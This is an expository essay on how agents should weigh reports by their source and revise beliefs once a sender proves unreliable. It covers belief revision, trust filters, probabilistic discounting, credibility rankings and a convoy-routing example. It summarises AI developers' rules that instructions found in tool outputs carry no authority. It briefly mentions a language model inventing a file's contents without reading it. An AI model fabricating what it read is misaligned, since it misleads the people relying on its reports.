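# Trust and source filtering in agent communication: re-evaluating what a sender said once it proves unreliable

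## What does it mean to filter information by its source?

Source filtering means deciding how far to believe a message based on who sent it as well as what it claims. People do this with witnesses, newspapers and weather apps. Software agents that work in groups have to do it too, because each agent sees only part of the situation and relies on others for the rest. The subject draws on the logic of belief change, probabilistic models of testimony and research into multi-agent systems. It has become a practical concern now that language models work in teams and send each other reports in ordinary prose. The harder problem arises when a sender turns out to be unreliable after an agent has already formed beliefs, and perhaps made plans, based on what that sender said.

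Suppose a planning agent must route a supply convoy to a town across a river but cannot see the terrain. A scout agent tells it in separate messages that the north bridge is open and that the depot on the near bank has fuel. The planner sends the convoy to refuel at the depot and then cross the bridge. The convoy finds the depot's tanks dry. The depot's log shows no delivery for a month, so the fuel report was already false when the scout sent it. The convoy has not yet reached the bridge, and only the scout has seen it. Should the planner still believe that the bridge is open?

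The dry tanks are evidence about the scout's reliability, not about the bridge itself. They still matter to the planner's belief about the bridge, because that belief rests on the scout's report alone. How much the fuel error should count against the bridge report depends on why the scout made it, and that needs a separate argument.

### The vocabulary, on the example

A *report* is a message in which a *sender* claims that something is the case. The sender may be an agent, a tool such as a fuel gauge, a document or a person. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, writes a report as a pair (B, φ), where B is the agent that sent it and φ is the formula it asserts. In this notation, the planner received (scout, "the bridge is open") and (scout, "the depot has fuel"). An agent that stores only φ cannot filter by source, because it has discarded B.

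*Reliability* is how often a sender's reports are true, overall or on one subject. A scout might be right about roads nine times in ten but about stores only half the time, in which case its overall figure describes neither. *Trust* is the receiver's estimate of that reliability, together with its readiness to rely on it. A planner can therefore trust the scout more or less than the scout's reliability warrants. Hunter also notes a different sense of trust, the willingness to let another agent act on one's behalf, and sets it aside. For example, the planner might believe all of the scout's reports but be unwilling to let it drive the fuel truck.

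An agent may have low trust in a source because it believes the source is untrustworthy or because it knows too little about the source to judge. *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, 2016) defines trust as the degree to which an agent believes that a source is trustworthy, and distrust as the degree to which it believes that the source is untrustworthy. In this model, at most one of the two can be above zero, and both are zero when the planner has never dealt with a scout. A single scale on which distrust is one minus trust cannot represent this state. It would put the new scout at 0.5, the same as a scout with a long record of being right half the time, even though one new report should change the planner's opinion of the new scout much more.

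*Credibility* attaches to the particular claim: how believable it is, given its content and its sender. "The north bridge is open" is credible from this scout on an ordinary morning and less so on the morning after a flood. An agent with knowledge of its own can judge the content whatever it thinks of the source, as da Costa Pereira and colleagues point out. (Usage varies here. In some of the earlier models they review, credibility is a ranking of the agents themselves.)

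*Provenance* is the record of where a belief came from and what it was derived from. The record for the bridge is short, because that belief came directly from the scout this morning. The record for the route is longer, because the route is a derived belief. The planner built it from a map and two reports, one of which was false.

### Three things that "authority" can mean

Suppose a dispatcher with authority over the planner tells it to reach the town by noon and adds that the north bridge is open. The planner must carry out the order, but the dispatcher's rank does not make the claim about the bridge more credible, since the dispatcher may be in an office a hundred miles away. An engineer who inspects bridges has authority on the subject but cannot give the planner orders. The scout has neither kind of authority, only a track record of reports that later turned out true or false. The planner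 can tally that record itself, whereas authority usually comes from a role or credential that someone else conferred.

These are easy to confuse because in many organisations the same person has all of them. The published rules of two AI developers keep at least the first separate from the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds an application, then the user's instructions, then default guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages come last, under the label "No Authority". A model should ignore an instruction in such text unless someone higher in the order has delegated authority to it. Even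 without explicit delegation, a model may in some cases treat a relevant tool output as carrying implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This ranking comes from the October 2025 edition; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026 but mention no change to the order of authority.

If a developer connects the scout to the planner as a tool, the scout's messages rank last. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation. It is not meant to settle which facts to believe. Suppose the scout writes "the north bridge is open, so leave now". The planner doesn't have to follow the instruction to leave, but the scout's low rank doesn't make its report about the bridge any less likely to be true. A well-calibrated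 sensor on the bridge would have no authority either, and the planner would be foolish to ignore its readings.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), goes a little further into belief. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to, from everything else that reaches the model. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should not simply carry them out. When one instance of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and whatever they send back is a conversational input. The planner is in almost exactly this position, since it can give the scout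 orders but receives only reports in return.

Askell and Carlsmith ask for good judgement about how far to believe such inputs. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there’s clear evidence it is faulty", but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. This advice is sensible, and it makes trust depend on evidence about the sender, which no ranking of roles does. But it doesn't solve the planner's problem. The model should stop trusting a tool once there is clear evidence of a fault, but the advice doesn't cover what should happen to the outputs it accepted last week.

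### Belief revision and the success postulate

Logicians have a well-developed theory of *belief revision*, the process of changing a set of beliefs to accommodate new information without contradiction. In this literature, an agent "believes" a statement when it holds the statement as true and reasons from it, which implies nothing about an inner life. Belief revision is difficult because logic rarely determines which old belief to give up. Suppose the planner believes that the bridge is open, that the depot has fuel, and that if both are true the convoy will arrive by noon. It then learns that the convoy will not arrive by noon. At least one of the three beliefs is false, but their logical form doesn't show which.

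Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out the best-known theory of belief revision in 1985, known by their initials as AGM. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Revising K by a new sentence φ gives a new set, K\*φ, and the theory consists of postulates that any rational way of revising should satisfy. The guiding idea is minimal change, which means keeping as many of the old beliefs as consistency allows. One can picture the agent ranking possible states of the world by how plausible they are given its current beliefs. When it learns φ, it takes the most plausible states in which φ is true and believes whatever holds in all of them.

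The *success postulate* requires that φ belong to K\*φ, meaning that the agent believes φ after revising by φ. A companion postulate requires the new set to be consistent, provided that φ does not contradict itself. Together, the postulates imply that whenever such a φ conflicts with the agent's old beliefs, the agent must give up some of those beliefs.

This works well for the planner's own discovery at the depot. It sees dry tanks, revises by "the depot has no fuel", and drops its old belief that there was fuel. But the scout may then repeat its message that the depot has fuel. If a report is treated simply as new information, the success postulate requires the planner to believe it and give up what it has just seen. A second look at the tanks switches the belief back, and a third message from the scout switches it again. If two scouts disagree, the planner believes whichever wrote last.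 Anyone who can message the planner can make it believe any consistent claim in one attempt. Hunter calls the assumption behind the postulate "clearly untrue" where information comes from an untrusted source, and he counts it as a merit of his own operator that it does not always satisfy the postulate.

The postulate suits AGM revision, which describes how an agent accommodates information it has already decided to accept. Hunter treats AGM revision as the ideal case in which the receiver trusts the new information completely, and direct observation comes close to that. The postulate can also hold for reports if the new information is that *the scout reported* that the depot has fuel. The planner can always accept this, since it has the message in hand. But it must still decide whether to infer φ from "the scout reported φ", and the AGM postulates don't cover that step because they don't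 include senders.

Their absence has a second consequence, which matters more for the bridge. Suppose the planner stores "the bridge is open" and "the depot has fuel" as two separate beliefs and changes as little as consistency requires. When it finds the tanks dry, it drops the belief about the fuel but keeps the one about the bridge, because an open bridge is compatible with an empty depot. Perhaps it should keep that belief, but it would do so without considering that the same scout made both claims, which is the only thing connecting them.

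### Putting a filter in front

Hunter's remedy is to process a report before revision begins. For each sender, the receiver divides the possible states of the world into groups, called cells, so that it trusts the sender to tell states in different cells apart but not states within the same cell. Say the planner trusts the scout about roads and not about stores. With two facts in play there are four possible states, and they fall into two cells:

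- bridge open with fuel at the depot, and bridge open without fuel;
- bridge closed with fuel at the depot, and bridge closed without fuel.

The scout reports "the bridge is open and the depot has fuel", which is true in one of the four states. The filter widens the report to include every state in the same cell as that one, which leaves only "the bridge is open". The planner then revises its beliefs by this weaker claim, using ordinary AGM revision, and doesn't take in the claim about fuel. If all four states are in a single cell, the planner trusts the scout about nothing and its beliefs don't change. The planner trusts the scout completely if each state has its own cell, and the success postulate then holds again.

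In Hunter's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient with a throat infection and remarks in passing that the diamond in the patient's necklace is a fake. The patient, who initially believed they were healthy and the diamond was real, should accept the diagnosis but still believe the diamond is real. A filter can block the doctor's claim about the diamond without preserving the patient's belief that it is real. Hunter stipulates a plausibility ranking with just two levels, with the state the patient believed in at the top and all others tied below it. Under that ranking, "ill with a real diamond" and "ill with a fake" are equally plausible, so the patient would be left with no opinion about the diamond. To preserve the belief that it is real, the ranking has to treat illness with a real diamond as a smaller departure from the patient's earlier beliefs than illness with a fake.

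So far this concerns only expertise, but a sender can also be dishonest or biased. Knowing what it is competent in then doesn't help much, because a scout who knows the roads perfectly is also the one best placed to lie about them. In da Costa Pereira and colleagues' model, the degree to which a receiver accepts a message depends on how believable the content is, how competent the source is in the relevant domain, and what the receiver believes about the source's nature and goals. These beliefs include whether the source is malicious and whether its goals help, conflict with or merely coexist with the receiver's own. Because acceptance is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no decision, the model needs a rule for combining these factors. Such rules differ a good deal in the effect they allow a report to have.

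### Admitting, weighing, re-evaluating

The planner can filter information by source at three moments. It *admits* a report when it decides whether the message, or some part of it, should affect its beliefs at all. Hunter's cells do this, and so does a cruder rule such as discarding messages from unknown senders. It *weighs* a report when it decides how strongly to believe what it has admitted. It might believe the scout about the bridge enough to choose the northern route, but still look up the next crossing downstream. It *re-evaluates* a report when a change in its estimate of the sender leads it to reconsider something it accepted earlier, as it should with the bridge report once it reaches the depot.

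Admission and weighing overlap, since giving a report no weight is much like not admitting it. Re-evaluation differs because it depends on what the planner stored. When a message arrives, the planner has both the content and the sender's name. If it stores only "north bridge: open", it can later lose all trust in the scout and still be unable to tell that the report came from the scout. It will then do *forward-only updating*, lowering its trust in whatever the scout sends next but leaving the earlier report unchanged, and will still send the convoy towards the bridge.

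Hunter's filter would let this happen. He leaves how trust develops over time outside the scope of his model. One could give the planner a new set of cells after the depot, under which it trusts the scout about nothing. But the operator takes only the current beliefs and the next report as inputs, and the belief about the bridge is already among the current beliefs, with no record of its source. Strict filtering can also lose good information. If the planner had rejected the scout's messages at the outset and later learned that the scout was excellent, it could reinstate them only if it had kept them.

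## How much should a report count, given who sent it?

In the morning, before anyone has checked the depot's tanks, the planner has one message about the bridge, from a scout with a decent record, and must decide how confident to be that the bridge is open. Some methods express that confidence as a probability, the obvious choice because confidence comes in degrees. Others do without probabilities because an agent often has no numbers to put in. The methods differ most when senders disagree or report on things they know little about.

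### A sender that either knows or guesses

Suppose the scout is one of two kinds. A reliable scout has looked at the bridge and is right with probability a. A guessing scout hasn't looked, and is right half the time. The planner can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but puts the chance that the scout is reliable at r. If the bridge is open, the scout will report "open" with probability

r·a + (1 − r)/2

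and if the bridge is closed, it will send the same report with probability

r·(1 − a) + (1 − r)/2.

With r = 0.8 and a = 0.95, the probability of the scout's report is 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86 if the bridge is open and 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 if it is closed. Bayes' theorem weights each figure by the planner's prior probability for that state of the bridge. If the planner thought the two states equally likely, the probability that the bridge is open is now 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14) = 0.86. It would be 0.95 if the planner knew the scout was reliable, and is nine points lower because the planner doesn't know whether the scout looked.

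The answer equals 0.86 only because the prior was even. What the report really contributes is the ratio of 0.86 to 0.14, which multiplies the odds of an open bridge by about six, whatever those odds were. On the morning after a flood, with a prior of 0.2, the same message from the same scout takes the planner only to 0.61. (It should also lower r a little, since an unlikely report is some evidence against its sender.)

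Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give the rule for any sender that two numbers can describe, the chance of a positive report when the claim is true and the chance of one when it is false. One of a sender's answers can be more reliable than the other. Some tests for prime numbers always answer "prime" when the number is prime, but sometimes also when it isn't, so "not prime" is proof and "prime" is only evidence. A scout can also favor one answer, and a report that goes against that habit counts for more. If a scout says "open" nine times in ten when it guesses, because most bridges are open, then after hearing "open" the planner can be 0.81 confident that the bridge is open, instead of 0.86. After hearing "closed", it can be 0.93 confident that the bridge is closed.

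Further reports multiply the odds again, provided the senders err independently. Two such scouts who inspect the bridge separately and agree bring the planner to 0.97. One scout who reports "open" twice brings it only to 0.94, even with a fresh observation or guess each time, because it is the same kind of scout both times. If the second message repeats the first, the figure stays at 0.86. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, find this difference between the two best-known models in the philosophical literature. Erik Olsson's model treats several reports from one source as independent, for ease of computation, whereas applications of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model represent the reports together. Agents that forward and summarise each other's messages need the second approach.

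Bovens and Hartmann also assume that the unreliable kind guesses rather than lies, and their reliable kind is never wrong. Merdes and colleagues point out that this assumption represents the receiver's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its reports, and isn't meant to describe how real sources produce their answers. The choice matters a lot when r is low. If the unreliable kind guesses, "open" from a sender with r = 0.2 still raises the planner's probability that the bridge is open to 0.59. If the unreliable kind always reports the opposite of the truth, the same message lowers that probability to 0.19, making "open" good evidence that the bridge is closed.

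Olsson's model allows for the whole range from perfect reliability to systematic lying, so it can handle a source that is consistently wrong, such as a gauge with its dial fitted backwards. But a receiver that uses it can also mistake an honest sender for a liar and then treat true reports as evidence that their claims are false. Merdes and colleagues note that if systematic liars are rare, ruling them out by assumption may make the receiver's beliefs more accurate. There is also a strategic reason to rule them out, because a sender that knows the planner inverts its messages can steer the planner as easily as a trusted sender can.

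### Leaving part of the belief undecided

As with trust in an untried scout, a probability of 0.5 that the bridge is open can mean balanced evidence or no evidence at all. Belief functions, the central tool of Dempster–Shafer theory, distinguish the two cases. They divide one unit of belief, called mass, among sets of possibilities. For the bridge, these sets are "open", "closed", and "open or closed", and the last gets whatever mass the evidence leaves undecided.

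*Trust discounting* takes the masses that the report would justify if the sender were reliable, multiplies them by the planner's trust in the sender, and moves the remainder to "open or closed". If a reliable scout's report would put 0.95 on "open" and 0.05 on "closed", trust of 0.8 reduces these to 0.76 and 0.04 and leaves 0.20 on "open or closed". In Haenni and Hartmann's terms, the claim that the bridge is open then has a degree of support of 0.76 and a degree of possibility of 0.96, which is one minus the support for its opposite. The difference between the two measures the planner's ignorance. With no trust, all the mass moves to "open or closed" and none to "closed".

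Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which he has developed since the 1990s, applies the same idea to the sender as well as the claim. An opinion in this system consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, plus a base rate to use where evidence is missing. The planner has an opinion about the scout, and the scout's report amounts to an opinion about the bridge. The original discounting rule multiplies the scout's belief and disbelief about the bridge by the planner's belief in the scout. Everything else, including the planner's disbelief in the scout, becomes uncertainty about the bridge.

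Say the planner's opinion of the scout is 0.8 belief and 0.2 disbelief. The result is again 0.76 for "open", 0.04 for "closed" and 0.20 undecided. If the planner needs a single number, it multiplies the undecided part by the base rate of 0.5 and adds that to the belief in "open", which gives 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.86, as before. Now suppose the planner strongly distrusts the scout, with 0.1 belief and 0.9 disbelief. The result is 0.095 for "open", 0.005 for "closed" and 0.90 undecided, for a probability of 0.545. Strong distrust makes the report almost worthless, but doesn't turn it into evidence that the bridge is closed.

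The match with Bayes' theorem depends on the even base rate. After the flood, a base rate of 0.2 gives 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, far above the Bayesian 0.61, because the base rate only affects the undecided part. A planner with real evidence about flooded bridges should enter it as a separate opinion and combine it with the one from the report. The extra bookkeeping gives the planner a measure of its uncertainty, which helps it decide whether to send a second scout. As Haenni and Hartmann show, the planner can also start with no prior, which suits cases where it has no information about how often bridges in the region close.

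### Accepting part of a report

Hunter's cells, the groups of states that the planner doesn't trust a sender to tell apart, need no numbers. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, extend this model and work out what follows from it. (They also supply the finer plausibility ranking that the necklace example needed.)

The boundaries between cells need not match the boundaries between individual facts. Suppose a scout on a distant hill can see trucks arriving on the far bank but not which of two bridges they used. The planner trusts it only to tell "at least one bridge is open" from "both are closed". If the scout reports that both bridges are open, the planner accepts only that at least one is. If it reports that both are closed, the planner accepts the whole report. A simple list of topics on which the scout is competent couldn't produce this result, because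 the scout isn't competent about either bridge alone.

A sender who knows the cells can exploit them. Booth and Hunter describe a lamp that shines brightly with two good batteries and dimly with one. You supply one battery, which you believe is good, and an adversary supplies the other, tests the lamp in private and tells you that its battery works. You shouldn't accept this, because the adversary may have seen a dim light and claimed that the working battery was its own. But if it tells you that *both* batteries work, you will believe it, because you trust it to tell bright from dim. The adversary can therefore get you to believe a claim you would otherwise reject by making a stronger one. Booth and Hunter call this manipulability and regard it as neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. That is reasonable for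 honest experts, but an agent that takes messages from strangers has more reason to worry, because the cells don't account for dishonesty.

Plain cells also can't settle a conflict between two competent senders, so Hunter replaces them with distances between states. The further apart two states are for a given sender, the more the receiver trusts that sender to tell them apart. In his example, a general practitioner and a specialist can both diagnose ear infections and skin cancer, but the patient trusts the specialist more about cancer. If they disagree about cancer, the patient raises the threshold distance at which a distinction counts until the reports no longer conflict. This discards the general practitioner's verdict on cancer first but keeps anything that doctor said about the ear. Booth and Hunter later tightened the conditions on these distances so that every threshold yields proper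 cells. Their *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* addresses information that a set of agents reports together.

### Ranking the informants

An agent may find it easier to say who is more credible than to say by how much, or about what. Tamargo, García and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling knowledge dynamics in multi-agent systems based on informants*, build a method on such a ranking, in which ties are possible. The agent stores every belief together with the name of its informant. A conclusion drawn from several beliefs is only as credible as the least credible informant behind it, and if there is more than one way to derive it, the best derivation counts. When a new report contradicts something the agent believes, the agent compares the sender with the credibility of the opposing belief. If the sender ranks lower, the agent rejects the report. Otherwise it accepts the report and removes the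 least credible link in each derivation of the opposite. (The formal definition gives ties to the newer report, though a remark near the end of the paper states the reverse.)

In their example, an agent wants to drive to a mountain village. Its informants, from least to most credible, are someone at a restaurant, someone at a gas station, the tourist office, the radio weather report and a traveller coming down from the village. The tourist office has told the agent that rain closes the road. The person at the gas station reports rain, so the agent concludes, with the gas station's level of credibility, that the road is closed. Someone at the restaurant denies that it is raining, and the agent ignores this. The radio then confirms the rain, which raises the conclusion's credibility to that of the tourist office, now the least credible source in the best derivation. When the traveller says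 that the road is open, the agent believes the traveller, discards the tourist office's rule and still believes that it is raining.

This is sensible, and the agent needed no probabilities to do it. But a ranking can't add up evidence. Suppose two independent scouts, each with a reliability of 0.86, say that the bridge is open, and one observer with a reliability of 0.95 says that it is closed. With an even prior, Bayes' theorem gives odds of about two to one that the bridge is open. An agent that follows the ranking believes the observer, and would still do so against ten scouts.

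A more serious weakness is that the ranking only matters when a report conflicts with something the agent believes. Otherwise, the agent accepts the report, even from the least credible informant on the list. The planner had no prior belief about the depot's tanks, so it would have accepted the fuel report from anybody. The sender's low rank would only have made the belief easier to overturn later.

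### Weighing arguments for and against

In a later paper, *Argumentative Credibility-based Revision in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tamargo, García and colleagues keep the ranking but change how the agent decides what to accept. An argument for a claim is a minimal set of statements that proves it. A counter-argument attacks at least one of those statements, and it counts only if its least credible source is at least as credible as the least credible source in the argument it attacks. The agent works out which arguments survive, taking into account that attackers can themselves be attacked. A cautious agent accepts the claim only if more surviving arguments support it than oppose it, and a more generous one also accepts a tie.

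A small constructed example shows the advantage over comparing weakest links. A low-ranked informant makes a claim, and the agent can build two proofs that the claim is false. Both proofs rely partly on statements from that same informant, so neither outranks the claim, and the agent accepts it under the weakest-link rule. To stay consistent, the agent must then discard a belief that came from a more credible source. Under the rule based on arguments, the two proofs defeat the single argument for the claim, so the agent rejects it and keeps the better-sourced belief. The example shows that the two rules can give different results and that the argument-based rule can give the better one, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

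Another of their examples concerns rank. Anna wants to go on holiday. Her boss tells her that there is work to do, but she rejects this because the company's only client, whom she considers more credible, has told her that there isn't. She also believes her colleague Paul, who has told her that he can stand in for her. Then Paul tells her that he is ill, and the boss tells her that if Paul is ill he can't stand in. She accepts the boss's conditional, but the claim that Paul is ill ends in a tie, because the argument against it rests on Paul's own earlier word. A human would believe the more recent message. The argument rule doesn't take the order of messages into account, so a cautious Anna goes on believing that Paul can stand in.

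### A high-ranking sender against one with a better record

Suppose the dispatcher, who outranks the planner, now says that the north bridge is closed. The dispatcher has often been wrong about bridges, so the planner gives it r = 0.2 and the scout r = 0.8. From an even prior, Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the bridge is open at 0.81, down from 0.86 on the scout's report alone. Belief functions give a similar result. The planner multiplies each of the scout's discounted masses by each of the dispatcher's, discards the products of contradictory masses and scales up the rest. This leaves 0.72 on "open", 0.09 on "closed" and 0.19 undecided. The discarded products total 0.14, which Haenni and Hartmann suggest treating as a measure of how far the sources conflict.

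With a ranking, the planner either accepts the dispatcher's report in full or ignores it. If it considers the scout more credible, it rejects the report and goes on believing that the bridge is open, exactly as before. If it ranks the dispatcher higher, it discards the scout's report. Hunter's distances are also all-or-nothing when two senders disagree on a single point. It therefore matters where the ranking comes from, and credibility can differ from rank in the organisation. Anna put the client above her boss on whether there was work, although her boss may still be entitled to order her to stay.

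None of these methods takes rank as a separate input, and I don't think they need to. A dispatcher that hears from twenty scouts may well be better informed than any one of them, but then its reports will be right more often and the planner can raise r accordingly. Before a sender has a track record, rank might justify a higher starting value. The planner should still check whether the dispatcher is repeating what this same scout told it, because then the two reports are not independent.

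### A trusted sender outside its subject

Suppose the scout is reliable about roads but no better than chance about stores. A planner that keeps one value of r per sender will apply 0.8 to the fuel report and become 86% confident that the depot has fuel. If the planner keeps a separate r for each subject, r for stores is zero and the report doesn't change its belief. Trust discounting also needs a separate value for each subject. With either method, the planner also has to split a message such as "the bridge is open and the depot has fuel" into parts and decide which subject each part belongs to.

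Booth and Hunter's cells were designed to handle trust that varies by subject. The rankings handle it badly, because if a doctor stands above a jeweller in a single order of credibility, the doctor's report about a diamond overrides the jeweller's. One could keep a separate order for each subject, but many conclusions depend on more than one subject. The convoy's arrival by noon depends on a report about a road and a report about fuel, and to find the weaker of the two, the planner must compare credibility on roads with credibility on fuel. It can do that only if the levels mean the same thing on every subject, which is close to using numbers.

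Arguments could help if the planner could argue about the sender. For example, it could argue that the scout's report on fuel proves nothing because the scout was on the ridge, and nobody can see into a tank from there. Tamargo and colleagues define a system in which credibilities are fixed labels rather than statements open to attack, and they propose changing this in future work.

### What the planner has to know beforehand

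| Method | What it needs | Where that could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem with two kinds of sender | A prior for the claim, r and a, preferably for each subject | How often such bridges close; past reports checked against the facts; published error rates, as for medical tests |
| Belief functions and subjective logic | A degree of trust in the sender; no prior is essential | Counts of right and wrong reports, with more uncertainty when there are few |
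| Cells | Which states the sender can tell apart | What the sender can see or measure; the specification of a tool; a person's training |
| Credibility order | Who is more credible than whom | Track records; the judgement of whoever sets up the system |
| Arguments | A credibility order and a stock of stored rules and beliefs | As for the order, plus the agent's own knowledge of the subject |

For a new group of agents, the cells are probably the easiest to fill in. A designer who knows that the scout has a camera and no fuel gauge can draw them before the scout sends any messages. The value of r requires experience, and how an agent gets it is a separate question. These theories mostly treat trust as already settled when the message arrives. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) makes the division explicit by defining what an agent should believe relative to a set of data it trusts.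 If the trusted data contradict each other, the set has to change, but the logic does not cover how to change it.

When a planner has no record of its senders, the messages themselves can still provide some information about reliability. *Belief integration and source reliability assessment* describes a trial-and-error method that assumes an order of reliability, combines the sources according to it, and checks whether the result fits the assumption. If the combined beliefs contradict something from a source that was assumed to be reliable, the planner can reject that order. However, several orders may pass the check, and a group of senders that repeat the same mistake will pass it easily. The probabilistic models have a similar problem, since a planner that judges senders by their claims and claims by their senders has to start with an assumption about one or the other. Merdes and colleagues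 simulated both Olsson's model and Bovens and Hartmann's, and concluded that neither solves this problem.

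## How does an agent learn that a sender is unreliable?

The planner needs a basis for the value r = 0.8 it has been using for its scout, and it has to revise that value when the convoy finds the tanks dry. A report can count against its sender if it conflicts with an observation, with something the receiver already believes, with what other senders report, or with another report from the same sender. Conflict with an observation, such as the dry tanks, is the strongest evidence because the planner can treat what the convoy sees as settled. The other conflicts show only that somebody is wrong, and the planner has to work out who.

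### Checking reports against observation

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this outcome-based updating. The receiver waits until it knows the truth and then records whether the report matched. This is how doctors learn the error rates of a pregnancy test. The final check serves as an *oracle*, meaning that the receiver assumes it is always right. As von Sydow and colleagues point out, one can always ask what justifies that assumption. It does little harm when the convoy looks into an empty tank, but a reading from a fuel gauge is really a report from another sender.

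The simplest record is a count of the sender's true and false reports. The planner starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s true reports and f false ones, its belief about the sender's reliability follows a Beta distribution with mean (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). Eight true reports and no false ones give a mean of 9/10. One false report then lowers it to 9/11, or about 0.82.

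In the model with two kinds of scout, r is again 0.8 and a is 0.95. The chance that the scout looked and was wrong is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the chance that it guessed and was wrong is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Given an error, the chance that the scout is the reliable kind is 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29.

The 0.82 is the chance that the scout's next report is true, while the 0.29 is the chance that the scout is the kind that looks. But the gap remains when both models are compared on the chance that the next report is true, which falls from 0.86 to 0.63 in the model with two kinds of scout.

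Most of the gap comes from what each model assumes about unreliability. One model assumes that a scout is either reliable or guessing. A guessing scout is ten times as likely to err, so one error divides the odds of reliability by ten. A true report multiplies those odds by only 1.9, so it takes between three and four true reports to offset one error. The counting model assumes a single fixed error rate, and one failure in nine is about what a scout that errs one time in ten would produce.

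The length of the record also matters. If guessing were a permanent trait and the planner started with even odds, eight true reports would raise r to 0.994, and one error would then lower it only to 0.94. The steep fall to 0.29 suits a scout the planner barely knows, or one that looks on some mornings and guesses on others. In the latter case, a long record can show that the scout looks four mornings in five, but the error is evidence about this morning. Counting works better for a noisy gauge, while the model with two kinds works better for a scout that may have skipped its patrol, or a language model that may have invented a file's contents instead of reading it.

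A receiver can also track reliability without probabilities. In *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief*, Hunter gives each sender a whole-number rank, which improves by a fixed amount when a report agrees with an observation and worsens by a fixed amount when it conflicts. In his example, an investigator at a crime scene trusts Juan but not Alma. Alma says that the door was forced and that there is a crowbar in the house, and Juan denies both. The investigator then finds a crowbar. If Juan had only just qualified as trusted, he loses that trust and Alma gains it, so the investigator now believes her about the door too. If Juan had a stronger reputation, he remains trusted after one mistake, and his later report about the door overrides hers.

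The formal rule is flawed because it counts a report as agreeing with an observation whenever the two are consistent. In the convoy example, dry tanks are consistent with an open bridge, so the scout would get credit for its bridge report. If the fixed reward and penalty are equal, this credit would cancel the penalty for the fuel report. The software that Hunter describes in the same paper avoids this by rewarding a report only when the observation implies it.

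### Learning what a sender knows about

The planner also needs a separate estimate for each subject. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) shows how a receiver can learn expertise by subject when it starts with no information about anyone. For example, a blood test confirms that patient 1 has condition X. Dr. A says that patient 2 also has it, and Dr. B disagrees. The receiver then learns that Dr. A had earlier said patient 1 did not have X. This shows that Dr. A lacks expertise on X, so the receiver believes Dr. B about patient 2, even though the blood test was only for patient 1.

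The model uses Hunter's cells, the groups of states that a sender can't tell apart, but the receiver has to infer them. The receiver learns from a report only that the actual state is in the same cell as some state in which the report is true. A report known to be false therefore shows that its sender lacks expertise on the subject, and a disagreement between two senders shows that at least one of them does. The receiver then assumes that every sender has as much expertise as the reports allow.

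What the planner believes about the bridge can depend on how "as much as possible" is defined. Suppose the scout had sent both claims in one message, "the bridge is open and the depot has fuel". If the planner maximises the number of individual facts on which senders are experts, it drops the fuel claim and believes the scout about the bridge. If it maximises the number of cells, it accepts neither claim. Singleton and Booth define both rules, and both satisfy their basic postulates.

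Their model assumes that senders are honest, that experts are never wrong, and that expertise doesn't change. A single verified error about a road would therefore permanently rule out the scout as an expert on that question. This corresponds to setting a = 1 in the model with two kinds, so that one error reduces r to zero.

Hunter and Tadey, in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*, let trust vary by degree. Their program, T-BEL, stores Hunter's distances between states, where a larger distance means more trust, and adjusts them as reports prove true or false. In their example, a radio announcer starts with a distance of 4 between sunny and non-sunny states. One false report of sunshine lowers the distance to 3, while five correct ones would instead raise it to 9. As before, only distances above a threshold count.

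However, T-BEL's default rule doesn't keep subjects separate. Suppose the planner starts with a distance of 4 between all states and a threshold of 3. The false fuel report reduces the distance between "bridge open, no fuel" and "bridge closed, fuel" because those states differ about fuel, even though they also differ about the bridge. T-BEL merges any states that it can connect through steps no longer than the threshold, so all four states end up in one cell. After one error about fuel, the planner no longer trusts the scout about either fuel or the bridge.

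### When a report conflicts with what the receiver believes

Often the receiver cannot observe whether a report was true and can only compare it with its own beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues review earlier simulation experiments in which isolated agents that adjusted their trust this way ended up about as accurate as agents that never adjusted it, and slightly less accurate when the source was in fact quite reliable. The agents did gain some advantage if they started out knowing how often such claims were true.

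The rule itself is natural. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you will probably think less of the stranger. In Olsson's model, the receiver has a belief p that a claim is true and an expected reliability t for the sender. When the sender asserts the claim, the receiver's new belief is

t·p / (t·p + (1 − t)(1 − p))

and it multiplies the weight on each possible reliability x by x·p + (1 − x)(1 − p), then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If p is low, this shifts weight towards low reliabilities.

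Suppose a bridge is open but the planner, relying on an old map, is 90% sure that it is closed. A new scout with an expected reliability of 0.67 (the prior from the simulations) inspects the bridge and correctly reports that it is open. The planner's belief that the bridge is open rises from 0.10 to 0.18, while its trust in the scout falls to 0.55. A second accurate report raises the belief to 0.21 and lowers trust to 0.47. The planner now considers the scout more likely to be wrong than right, so a third accurate report lowers its belief that the bridge is open to 0.19. Further accurate reports keep lowering both the belief and the trust.

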